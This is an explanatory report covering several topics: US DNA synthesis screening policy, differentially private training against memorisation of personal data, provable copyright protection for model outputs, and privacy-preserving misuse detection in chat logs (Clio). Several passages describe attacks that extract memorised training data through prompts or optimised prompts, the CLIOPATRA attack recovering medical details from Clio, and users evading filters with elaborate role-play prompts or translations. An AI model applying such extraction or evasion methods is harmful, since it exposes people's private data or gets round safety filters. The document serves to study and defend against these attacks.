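The United States first tied screening to research funding. An April 2024 framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from providers that followed its screening rules. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027.

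NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more bases through a screener that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years.

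Screeners must also report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. A system like SecureDNA never receives the order itself, so it could report only which company's order matched which hazard. The company would have to supply the sequence and the customer's name.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt, a co-founder of SecureDNA, told *Science* that the policy will make misuse harder, but criticised the 50-base threshold because people can join shorter pieces. SecureDNA's own threshold is 30 bases. Gronvall pointed out that benchtop machines already in use are exempt, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to take them back but doesn't require it. NIST also has a great deal to do in a short time, and its duties depend on available funds.

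According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the US health department will publish a list of suppliers that comply with the policy. Researchers need the list to know where they may buy, but it also helps attackers narrow down which suppliers might not screen.

Only Congress can extend the duty to everyone. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for this in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier. The House bill has been in committee since 31 August, and both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

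The United Kingdom issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad because suppliers want access to the American market, not through multilateral diplomacy. That incentive is weaker for suppliers with few American customers, and under the current policy it applies only to sales to federally funded researchers.

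## Personal data memorised by models: differentially private training

A language model has to learn from its training text, and it may later repeat some of that text, which can include private messages, medical notes and contact details. The adversary here is a user who can send the model any prompts and wants to extract this personal data, which may belong to people who have never used the model.

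### How often models repeat their training data

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models may memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that three open models, when continuing a passage from their training data, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in about 1% to 2% of attempts. For passages that occurred at least ten times in the training data, the rate was 2.8% for one of the models, OLMo 3, and 48.5% for another, Comma, though the Comma figure is based on only 26 passages.

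A match doesn't prove that the model memorised the passage, because capable models can also reproduce text they were not trained on, for instance by copying it from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on similar text from outside the training data.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang planted email addresses and phone numbers in the data used to fine-tune small models, and varied the number of copies. In one experiment with 50 such values, Google's open model Gemma 2 2B revealed none of them when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times and 98% when each appeared 50 times. An earlier study, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), found that frequency was a poor predictor of what a model memorises.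 The two results may both be right, because Noor and colleagues held everything else constant, while ordinary data also varies in other ways, such as language, which had a large effect in the earlier study.

### Why differential privacy fits

A model can repeat a record from memory only if that record influenced the model, and differential privacy limits this influence. Here, the procedure M in the definition is the whole training run, and its output is the trained model.

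Suppose a company's training data include a customer's random ten-digit account number. A model trained without that record could produce the number only by luck, say with probability 1 in 10 billion for a given set of prompts. If the company trains with ε = 2, a model trained on the record produces the number from the same prompts with probability at most 7.4 in 10 billion, plus δ.

Clever prompts can't get around this bound. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that no computation on the result of a differentially private procedure can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The guarantee therefore holds even if the company publishes the weights and other people fine-tune them, two steps that defeat many watermarks.

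### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, software computes a gradient for each example. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change the model to reduce its error on that example. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so leave a strong trace in the model.

The standard private method, DP-SGD, dates from 2016. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, set out a general version. Each training step works like this:

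1. Pick a random batch of examples and compute the gradient of each one separately.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to every number in the sum. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
4. Divide by the batch size and use the result to update the model.

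Take a model with two parameters, C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch of three examples:

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sentence | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Another ordinary sentence | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |
| A message with a phone number | (30, 40) | 50 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Without clipping, the average gradient would be (9.9, 13.2), which comes almost entirely from the message. The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 0.4). If the noise is (−0.7, 0.5), the noisy sum is (−0.4, 0.9), and dividing by three gives an update of about (−0.13, 0.30).

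Without the message, the clipped sum would have been (−0.3, −0.4), which is exactly 1 away. No example, however strange, can move the sum by more than C. The noise is about that large, so someone who sees the noisy sum can't tell with any confidence whether the message was in the batch.

Each step still reveals a little, and these privacy losses accumulate. If the same record is used in T steps, the results together reveal as much as a single step with √T times less noise, so 100 steps need ten times as much noise per step as a single step would for the same privacy. Choosing batches at random reduces the loss, because a record has no influence on the steps that leave it out, and outsiders don't know which steps those are. Software called a privacy accountant computes the total ε from the noise, the number of steps, the batch size and the number of records. Developers usually choose ε first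 and use the software to find the σ they need.

Clipping gradients without adding noise isn't enough to stop models from revealing memorised data. When Noor and colleagues tried it, Llama 3.2 1B revealed almost none of the planted values that appeared ten times in its training data, but all of those that appeared 50 times. With Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised the share revealed at 50 copies from 62% to 83%.

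### Smaller models and larger batches

The noise in the example is larger than the signal. But its size doesn't depend on the number of training examples in a batch, so the gradients can outweigh it when the batch is large. To study this, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, an older type of language model, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They found they could predict a model's error from the model's size, the number of training steps, and the ratio of noise to batch size.

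Private training works best with much smaller models and much larger batches than ordinary training. With a budget of 10^22 arithmetic operations, the best model has about 100 million parameters if trained privately and about 10 billion if trained ordinarily. Beyond some point, extra computing power hardly helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people and an ε of about 10 to train a billion-parameter model optimally.

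### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. Its model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, describes it as the largest open model trained this way at the time, and no larger one seems to have followed by December 2026.

The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes training on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles that Google used for its ordinary model Gemma 2 27B, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10). Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences each and σ = 0.61, so the noise in the average gradient was about a millionth of C per parameter. A given sequence was used in about four steps. Counting repeats, Google used roughly 53,000 tokens per parameter, while the usual recommendation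 for ordinary models is 20. The final error was within 1% of the value Google's scaling law had predicted.

The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
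| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. This is a slight overstatement, since GPT-2 scores higher than VaultGemma on three of the six tests used for both. VaultGemma loses most on TriviaQA, as expected, because DP-SGD limits memorisation of rare facts as well as private ones.

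Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, also compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which is larger but was trained on the same data. They had each model write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On recent science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, even though its training data could not have included these articles and Google's probably did. When VaultGemma hasn't learned a fact, it often states a false one instead of leaving it out.

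Google also tested the models for memorisation on about a million training passages. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some of them exactly or nearly exactly, while VaultGemma reproduced none.

### What counts as one record

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi point out that a random sample consists mostly of passages that occur once, which models rarely memorise anyway. They tested models on about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. The Pile is not Google's training set, so nobody outside Google knows how often each passage appeared in VaultGemma's training data.

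These results don't contradict the theorem, which protects one sequence at a time. A secret that occurs in k sequences is protected only at kε, and δ grows even faster. At ε = 2, five copies raise the factor from e² ≈ 7.4 to e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. Google's data mixture can contain the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

This is partly intended. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences contain. Otherwise it couldn't learn facts such as the capital of France. They recommend protecting each user's whole contribution where it is clear who wrote what. DP-SGD can do this by clipping the combined gradient of each user's text.

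Even then, other people may have written down the secret. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts two friends about her divorce. The friends then text each other about it, so removing all of Alice's messages leaves her secret in theirs. The privacy guarantee weakens as more people's data contain the secret. Some 300 reporters discussed the Panama Papers for a year before publication, and a guarantee of ε for each person becomes 300ε for the whole group, which is too weak to give meaningful protection.

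A model trained with differential privacy still learns general patterns, so it may correctly guess from a woman's posts that she is pregnant, even if its training data contained nothing about her. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover users' prompts, which the company running the model can read and store. The company also sees the training data unencrypted.

### Private fine-tuning

Many companies only want to protect their own data, so they can fine-tune an existing model with DP-SGD. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) reports that an image classifier trained privately from scratch reached 39.2% accuracy at ε = 8, while one pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

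Noise does less harm in fine-tuning than in training from scratch because the model already has most of the skills it needs. Developers can also train only a small part of the model. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. Training 10 million parameters instead of a billion makes the total noise ten times smaller.

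The survey *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest performance losses when language models such as GPT-2 are fine-tuned with differential privacy. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) argues that such tests mostly used models with under a billion parameters and simple tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. In its own experiments, training models on human preferences with DP-SGD reduced performance substantially.

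In Noor and colleagues' tests at ε = 5, none of the four models revealed any of the 800 planted values in any of three training runs, even when the training data contained 50 copies. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for 50 copies, because the factor is then e^250. But the models also learned less of what they were supposed to learn. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 73.8%, and Llama 3.2 1B's from 78.8% to 47.4%. Noor and colleagues used batches of only 64 examples, and larger batches would probably have reduced accuracy less.

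Differentially private fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model new facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles that included AI topics from after its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims about these topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private fine-tuning at ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. A hospital could therefore use private fine-tuning to teach a model the style of its discharge letters, but shouldn't rely on it to teach rare drug interactions.

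Google now seems to be concentrating on this use. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented tools for auditing privately tuned models and deploying them in the cloud.

### How large ε may be

Tramèr and colleagues call ε = 8 a fairly weak guarantee. But Noor and colleagues saw little difference between ε values of 3, 5 and 8 in their tests, and no planted value leaked at any of the three.

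The disagreement is partly about which harm matters. At ε = 8 the factor is about 3,000. This can raise the chance of guessing the ten-digit account number from 1 in 10 billion to about 3 in 10 million, plus δ, so the number is still safe if δ is small. But the same ε does little to hide whether a person was in the data, since an outsider's estimate of that probability can rise from 1% to 97%.

The dispute extends to far larger values of ε. McKenna and colleagues write that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against finding out who was in the data, but they cite studies in which even larger values stopped attackers from reconstructing records. Such results are useful, but they cover only the attacks the studies tried. A very large ε also doesn't remove the drawbacks of private training. At ε = 1,000, the best ratio of training text to model size still behaved more as it does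 at ε = 1 than as it does without privacy.

### Whether web text is public

Private fine-tuning protects only the data used for fine-tuning. Its defenders consider this enough because the original model learned from text that anyone could read, and its training did not depend on the private records. A company that wants to train a model on customers' chats can first train it on web text, where it learns grammar and the general form of a conversation, and then use the privacy budget for what is specific to its customers. Pretraining on public text improves accuracy so much that many private models would be useless without it.

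Tramèr and colleagues object to calling the result private. People post a phone number for one purpose, or somebody else posts it to harm them, and a model that repeats it can expose it to many more people. If such a person asks why a "private" model leaked their data, the developers can only answer that they didn't consider those data worth protecting. Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the gains will carry over to sensitive fields such as medicine, where records may look very little like the web. In a standard test, researchers pretrain on one set of images and fine-tune privately on another, but every category in the second set already occurs in the first.

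The two sides agree on what the mathematics guarantees but disagree about what people will understand by the word "private". Tramèr and colleagues have the better case, since few people would guess that the guarantee excludes everything about them on the web. A company could avoid the problem by saying which data the guarantee covers. Brown and colleagues go further and want developers to train language models only on text its authors meant for the public.

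VaultGemma is another option because its differentially private pretraining protects the web data too, though only for individual sequences. This protection does not extend to data added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, it revealed 46% of the values that they had planted 50 times. A company that wants to protect both sets of data has to use differential privacy in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

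### Deduplication and output filters

Deduplication, which removes repeated passages before training, needs less computation than differentially private training. Since repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation, this should prevent many leaks. It reduces accuracy only slightly and also makes differential privacy more effective by lowering k. But it doesn't protect a secret that occurs only once, and software that looks for identical passages will miss a phone number that appears in ten different sentences.

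An output filter compares each answer with a list of private text and blocks matches. It can stop exact copies no matter how often the text appeared in training, and it doesn't affect what the model learns. But a user may be able to get the same information in other words or in another language, and the company has to keep a searchable copy of the text it wants to protect. The filter also works only on the company's servers, so it doesn't help once someone else has the weights.

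## Copyrighted text in a model's output

Language models memorise novels, song lyrics and program code just as they memorise phone numbers. Some users ask for a famous text on purpose, but a user can also copy by accident. For example, a writer who asks a chatbot for an opening paragraph may get one from a novel they have never read. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, point out that such a user has no easy way to check whether the text is somebody else's.

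Differentially private training would make such copying rarer, but it would also prevent much that the law allows. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts or ideas. Revealing a patient's diagnosis violates privacy in any wording, but anyone may explain a cookbook's method in new words. A diagnosis may also be only a few bits of information, too little for copyright, which doesn't cover names, titles or slogans. The law also allows influence, so a novelist may read a hundred detective stories and then write another one. A tool for copyright can therefore let a model learn a great deal from each work, as long as the model doesn't reproduce it. In one respect, copyrighted text is harder to protect than personal data, because thousands of web pages may quote the same poem.

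### A model that never saw the work

To prove copying in a US court, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Vyas and colleagues built their definition, near access-freeness (NAF), around access. For every copyrighted work C, pick a "safe" model that trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

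p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

Summing this inequality over all outputs that resemble C gives the same bound on the probability of producing any of them. The bound holds for every set of outputs, so it doesn't depend on a definition of "substantially similar". The safe model could write a page of C only by luck. If its chance is 2^(−200) and k is 20 bits, the real model's chance is at most 2^(−180). If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it back, both models will return it, which the definition permits. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor.

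Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead divide the data into two halves so that each work is in at most one of them, and train a model on each half. For any work, at least one of the two models, q1 or q2, has never seen it. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two:

p(y) = min{q1(y), q2(y)} / Z,

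where Z is the sum of all these minimums. Suppose a poem is in the first half of the data, and a prompt has three possible outputs:

| Output | q1 | q2 | Smaller | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the poem | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| New poem A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| New poem B | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The minimums add up to Z = 0.31. The combined model's probability for any output is at most q1/Z and at most q2/Z, so k is log₂(1/0.31), or about 1.7 bits. q1 copies the poem 70 times as often as the model that never saw it, while the combined model copies it about 3 times as often.

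Z equals 1 minus the total variation distance between q1 and q2, where that distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The guarantee is therefore strong when the two models mostly agree. If each model writes its own memorised poem half the time and they otherwise agree, the combined model never writes either poem.

A variant uses a model trained on all the data. The server draws an answer from this model and keeps it only if every safe model gives it at least 1/2^k of the probability that this model does. Otherwise, the server draws again.

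### From small experiments to large models

The original experiments were small. In one, Vyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and added many copies of two images that stood in for copyrighted works. An ordinary model reproduced both. The variant with redrawing, at a threshold of 500 bits, rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 samples was a copy. An exact image of this kind carries about 7,700 bits, so even at this threshold the chance of an exact copy is below 2^(−7000) under the bound.

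In the other experiment, they combined two language models with 350 million parameters each. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either one alone. Over ordinary web text, k averaged 0.23 bits per token, about 7% of the entropy, but it is largest where one model has memorised a passage.

*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) tested that case with models deliberately trained until they repeated their data. The paper's method, CP-Fuse, reproduced substantially less memorised text than the original method. CP-Fuse keeps the whole text generated so far about equally likely under both models.

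In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) avoid splitting the data by using a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the method starts with the safe model's probabilities and moves them towards those of a stronger model, up to a limit. They paired a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters with Llama 3.1 70B and tested for copying with passages from 16 novels. At settings that removed at least three quarters of the extra copying, 53% of the claims in biographies written by the pair were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. The method made the large model only about 1.1 times slower. Instructing models not to copy hardly helped.

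These are good results, but the theorem doesn't explain them. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, examined the setting that He and colleagues use, which allows about 4.3 bits per token, or about 866 bits for a 200-token answer. The safe model writes a typical protected passage of 50 tokens with probability of about 2^(−231). Multiplying that by 2^866 gives an upper bound far above 1, which excludes nothing. The budget was too large to give a meaningful guarantee for any of the 758 passages tested. A sixth of the budget does give a meaningful guarantee, but AI judges then found the answers no better than the safe model's own.

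The paper's alternative is to have the safe model write n complete drafts and let any scoring program choose one. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the drafts, so its probability is at most n times what it was under the safe model. With 64 drafts, that is an increase of at most a factor of 64, or 6 bits, however long the answer is. But the stronger model never writes any of the text, and the largest openly licensed model that passed the paper's checks had 7 billion parameters, so providers so far have to choose between a strong guarantee and most of a frontier model's ability.

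### Compared with differential privacy

Differentially private training implies near access-freeness, where the safe model comes from the same private training run without the work. If δ is zero and each work is in only one record, the output, averaged over the randomness of training, is near access-free with 2^k = e^ε. At ε = 2, k is about 2.9 bits.

The reverse doesn't hold, because NAF restricts only what users receive. The weights of q1 may contain every book in its half of the training data word for word, so the provider has to keep the weights on its own servers. NAF also limits only increases in an output's probability, while differential privacy limits both increases and decreases. Suppose q1 and q2 have each memorised a different poem. Each produces its own poem once in 1,000 answers and the other's once in a million, and the two models agree on everything else. The training method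 changes a poem's probability a thousandfold, so its ε is at least 6.9. But the combined model produces each poem only about once in a million answers, and k is about 0.0014 bits.

The two-model construction avoids the noise and very large batches of DP-SGD, but each model trains on only half the data and the server has to run both.

If the poem is in both halves, the construction fails without warning. If q1 stays at (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and q2 is (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), the minimums add up to 0.95 and the combined model copies the poem 74% of the time. The calculated k now measures the distance from models that are no longer safe, so its drop to 0.07 bits does not indicate better protection.

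If a work appears in at most m documents, the provider can divide the data into m + 1 parts, train a model on each, and take the smallest probability that any of the models gives for each output. At least one of the models won't have seen the work. For a poem quoted on 1,000 pages, the provider would need 1,001 models, each trained on a tiny share of the data. Differential privacy gives no useful protection at 1,000 copies either. In practice, providers have to find related documents and put them in the same part. These include translations and parodies, which are much harder to find than exact copies.

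### Can copyright be reduced to privacy?

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023), by legal scholars and computer scientists, argues that both NAF and differential privacy are too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

They are too strict because they suppress lawful influence. US courts have allowed a film to borrow a play's general plot, the broadcaster CBS to use a writer's theory about the gangster John Dillinger, and the rap group 2 Live Crew to parody "Oh, Pretty Woman". If the first output in the table is a parody that a model could write only after training on the poem, the same arithmetic reduces its probability from 70% to 3%. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that a safe model trained on the poem that has learned only its lawful uses wouldn't fix this. The final model has to stay close to every safe model, including those for other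 works, and any of them that doesn't use the poem will make the parody improbable.

They are too lenient because protected expression also reaches a model through other works. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith allowed one illustration based on her portrait of Prince, and Andy Warhol made 16 pictures from the portrait. A model trained on Warhol's series could reproduce the original elements of Goldsmith's photograph without being trained on the photograph itself. That output might infringe her copyright even if Warhol's pictures were lawful.

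Vyas and colleagues left out fair use, which makes their definition more conservative, and said that their work cannot rule out infringement in all settings. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man but accepts both criticisms. In Cohen's view, a condition that is too strict has drawbacks but still prevents infringement, while one that is too lenient does not prevent it.

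That view is reasonable for a company that wants to avoid copying, but it would be a bad rule for a court because it would forbid lawful parodies. Elkin-Koren and colleagues were mainly warning against using such measures to establish infringement. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) has since proposed something close to that, treating an image model's strong dependence on one concept in its training data as a sign of infringement.

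Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann raised a further legal objection, which Cohen also accepts. Someone who copied from the plaintiff can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. NAF can therefore make copies rarer, but it isn't a defence once a copy has appeared.

### Copying that the definition allows

Cohen also proved that a model can satisfy NAF and still reveal whole works, because the bound applies to each answer separately. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and the real model answers the prompt "i" with the i-th bit of a book. No answer is more than twice as likely as under the safe model, so k is 1, but a user who asks for every bit gets the whole book. A smaller k only slows this down. At k = 0.1, the model can still give the right bit 53.6% of the time, so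 if a user asks for the same bit 10,000 times, the majority answer is almost certainly right.

A similar problem came up in court over Google Books, which shows short snippets of scanned books. Authors argued that users could piece the books together from the snippets. According to Elkin-Koren and colleagues, the claim failed only because Google had limited the snippets and blocked some pages.

Cohen's other example uses a single prompt that contains only ideas. It assumes a training method that stores each work under a summary of its ideas. Given the summary, q1 outputs the work with certainty, while q2, which was not trained on it, does so with a probability of one in a billion. Every other output has probability zero under q1, so the combined model always outputs the work. The theorem still holds, because k is about 30 bits for this prompt, but a user who supplied nothing protected gets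 an exact copy.

Real models are not lookup tables, but in 2024 Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi found a similar weakness by attacking image models. According to Cohen, prompting with a training image's own caption produced a copy in 0.40% of single attempts, and repeated attempts raised the rate to 13.64%. With specially optimised prompts, the rates were 8.52% and 77.36%. The attacked system differed somewhat from the one Vyas and colleagues analysed, so Cohen treats the result as strong evidence, but not proof, of a weakness in their method.

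### The clean room

Companies that want to imitate a competitor's product lawfully sometimes use a clean room. One team describes what the product does, and another team, which has never seen the product, builds a new one from the description. Cohen's definition compares a real user with the same user in an imaginary clean room, where the model was trained without a given work or anything derived from it. The user is β-blameless if, for every work, the chance of producing something substantially similar to it in that work's clean room is at most β. A training method protects users if every β-blameless user has at most a small probability κ of copying anything in the real world.

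This covers the whole session, including all the prompts and the user's own edits, so it rules out both of Cohen's examples. A user who types in a poem and asks for it back would also copy it in the clean room, so that user gets no protection.

Differentially private training meets the definition if no more than one training item derives from any one copyrighted work. Cohen calls such a data set "golden". If N is the number of copyrighted works represented in the data, the risk is at most

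κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

In a golden data set, removing a work removes at most one record, so differential privacy limits how much the removal can affect the entire session. The small risks for the N works then add up.

With ε = 2, 20,000 works and a negligible δ, a user with a β of one in a billion has a risk of at most about 0.015%. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about three in a billion. Cohen's illustration gives one in a million, which doesn't match the formula. Cohen guesses that careful users can reach a β between one in a million and one in a billion.

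Users can't measure their own β. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can keep it small, only the everyday observation that they write original things despite all they have read. Building a golden data set of tens of thousands of items seems feasible but expensive, and Cohen calls building one large enough for pretraining hopeless, so the theorem is more useful for fine-tuning.

Cohen also suggests that the provider should pay for copying if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could check how often it appears, whereas nobody can reconstruct what a user would have written with a different model.

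### What courts have decided

The best-known American cases have depended on how companies obtained and used works, not on what their models output. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic settled the claim over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion (Mills, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, 2026), and even a perfect guarantee about its models' outputs would not have prevented that claim.

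Preventing copied text in a model's output would not have helped ROSS Intelligence in court. The company trained a legal research tool on 2,243 headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, from the Westlaw database. The tool gave lawyers passages from court opinions, so the case didn't depend on copied headnotes in its answers. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court held that the headnotes were protected and that using them to build a competing product was not fair use. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the decision as the first appellate ruling on AI training in the United States. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

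European courts have dealt with memorisation more directly, and two rulings from November 2025 reached opposite conclusions. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the song lyrics they could reproduce. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image model were not an infringing copy. It did find some trademark infringement in the model's outputs, a kind of infringement that NAF doesn't cover.

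In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, written for the EU's Court of Justice and dated 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026) concludes that training involves reproducing works. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and it treats the questions about training as hypothetical. The actual dispute is about news articles that Google's chatbot retrieves while answering. Neither NAF nor differentially private training restricts retrieved text, since the model can reproduce it without having learned it.

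No court appears to have used NAF, differential privacy or a similar bound to decide a case. More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending, and it remains unsettled whether weights that might output a work count as a copy of it. A. Feder Cooper and the law professor Mark Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of the cases, predict in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that US courts will ask how easily someone can extract the work. A bound on the probability of a copy would be relevant evidence if courts test the service that customers use. It would help much less if they test the weights, because the two-model construction allows each model to hold complete copies of the works in its half.

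## Finding misuse in chat logs without reading them

Some chatbot misuse is visible only across many conversations. One request for a polite letter about a delayed bank transfer looks harmless, but if a thousand accounts ask for the same letter in one week, someone may be running a fraud. A provider can search its stored chats, as OpenAI could to check whether its model wrote a text, but it has to know what to search for. Its staff can't read millions of messages a day, and users who have told a chatbot about an illness or a business plan don't want staff reading their chats.

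The provider therefore needs a report on what users are doing that doesn't reveal what any one of them wrote. The adversary is anyone who sees the report and tries to learn about a particular user's conversations.

### Clio

In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, which leaves the reading to its model Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out the steps:

1. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
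2. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and software groups the lists into clusters.
3. The software drops every cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. In a final check, Claude removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

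Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test its accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful topics, partly because Claude tends to be evasive about such material.

Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to apply differential privacy to such rich descriptions, so they relied on these rules and tested them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an automated grader found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The test is good evidence about ordinary chats, but it didn't include an adversary trying to defeat the rules. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from up to 65% of the artificial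 chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio.

### The misuse Clio found

Clio found a large group of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together the accounts formed a spam operation, so Anthropic banned them. Clio also found accounts that used one elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others that resold access to Claude.

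Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety filters. The filters had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

For safety work, however, Anthropic switches off two of Clio's privacy protections, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, so it caught the spammers without them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can link the results of these runs to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised people may see them. Some of these people also read conversations from suspicious clusters. Even without the two protections, Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many chats.

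### Urania

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that does give a differential privacy guarantee. The guarantee applies to the published summaries, rather than to a model as in private training.

1. A model converts each conversation into a list of numbers. A differentially private algorithm finds the centres of the clusters, so that no conversation can move them much, and the software assigns each conversation to its nearest centre.
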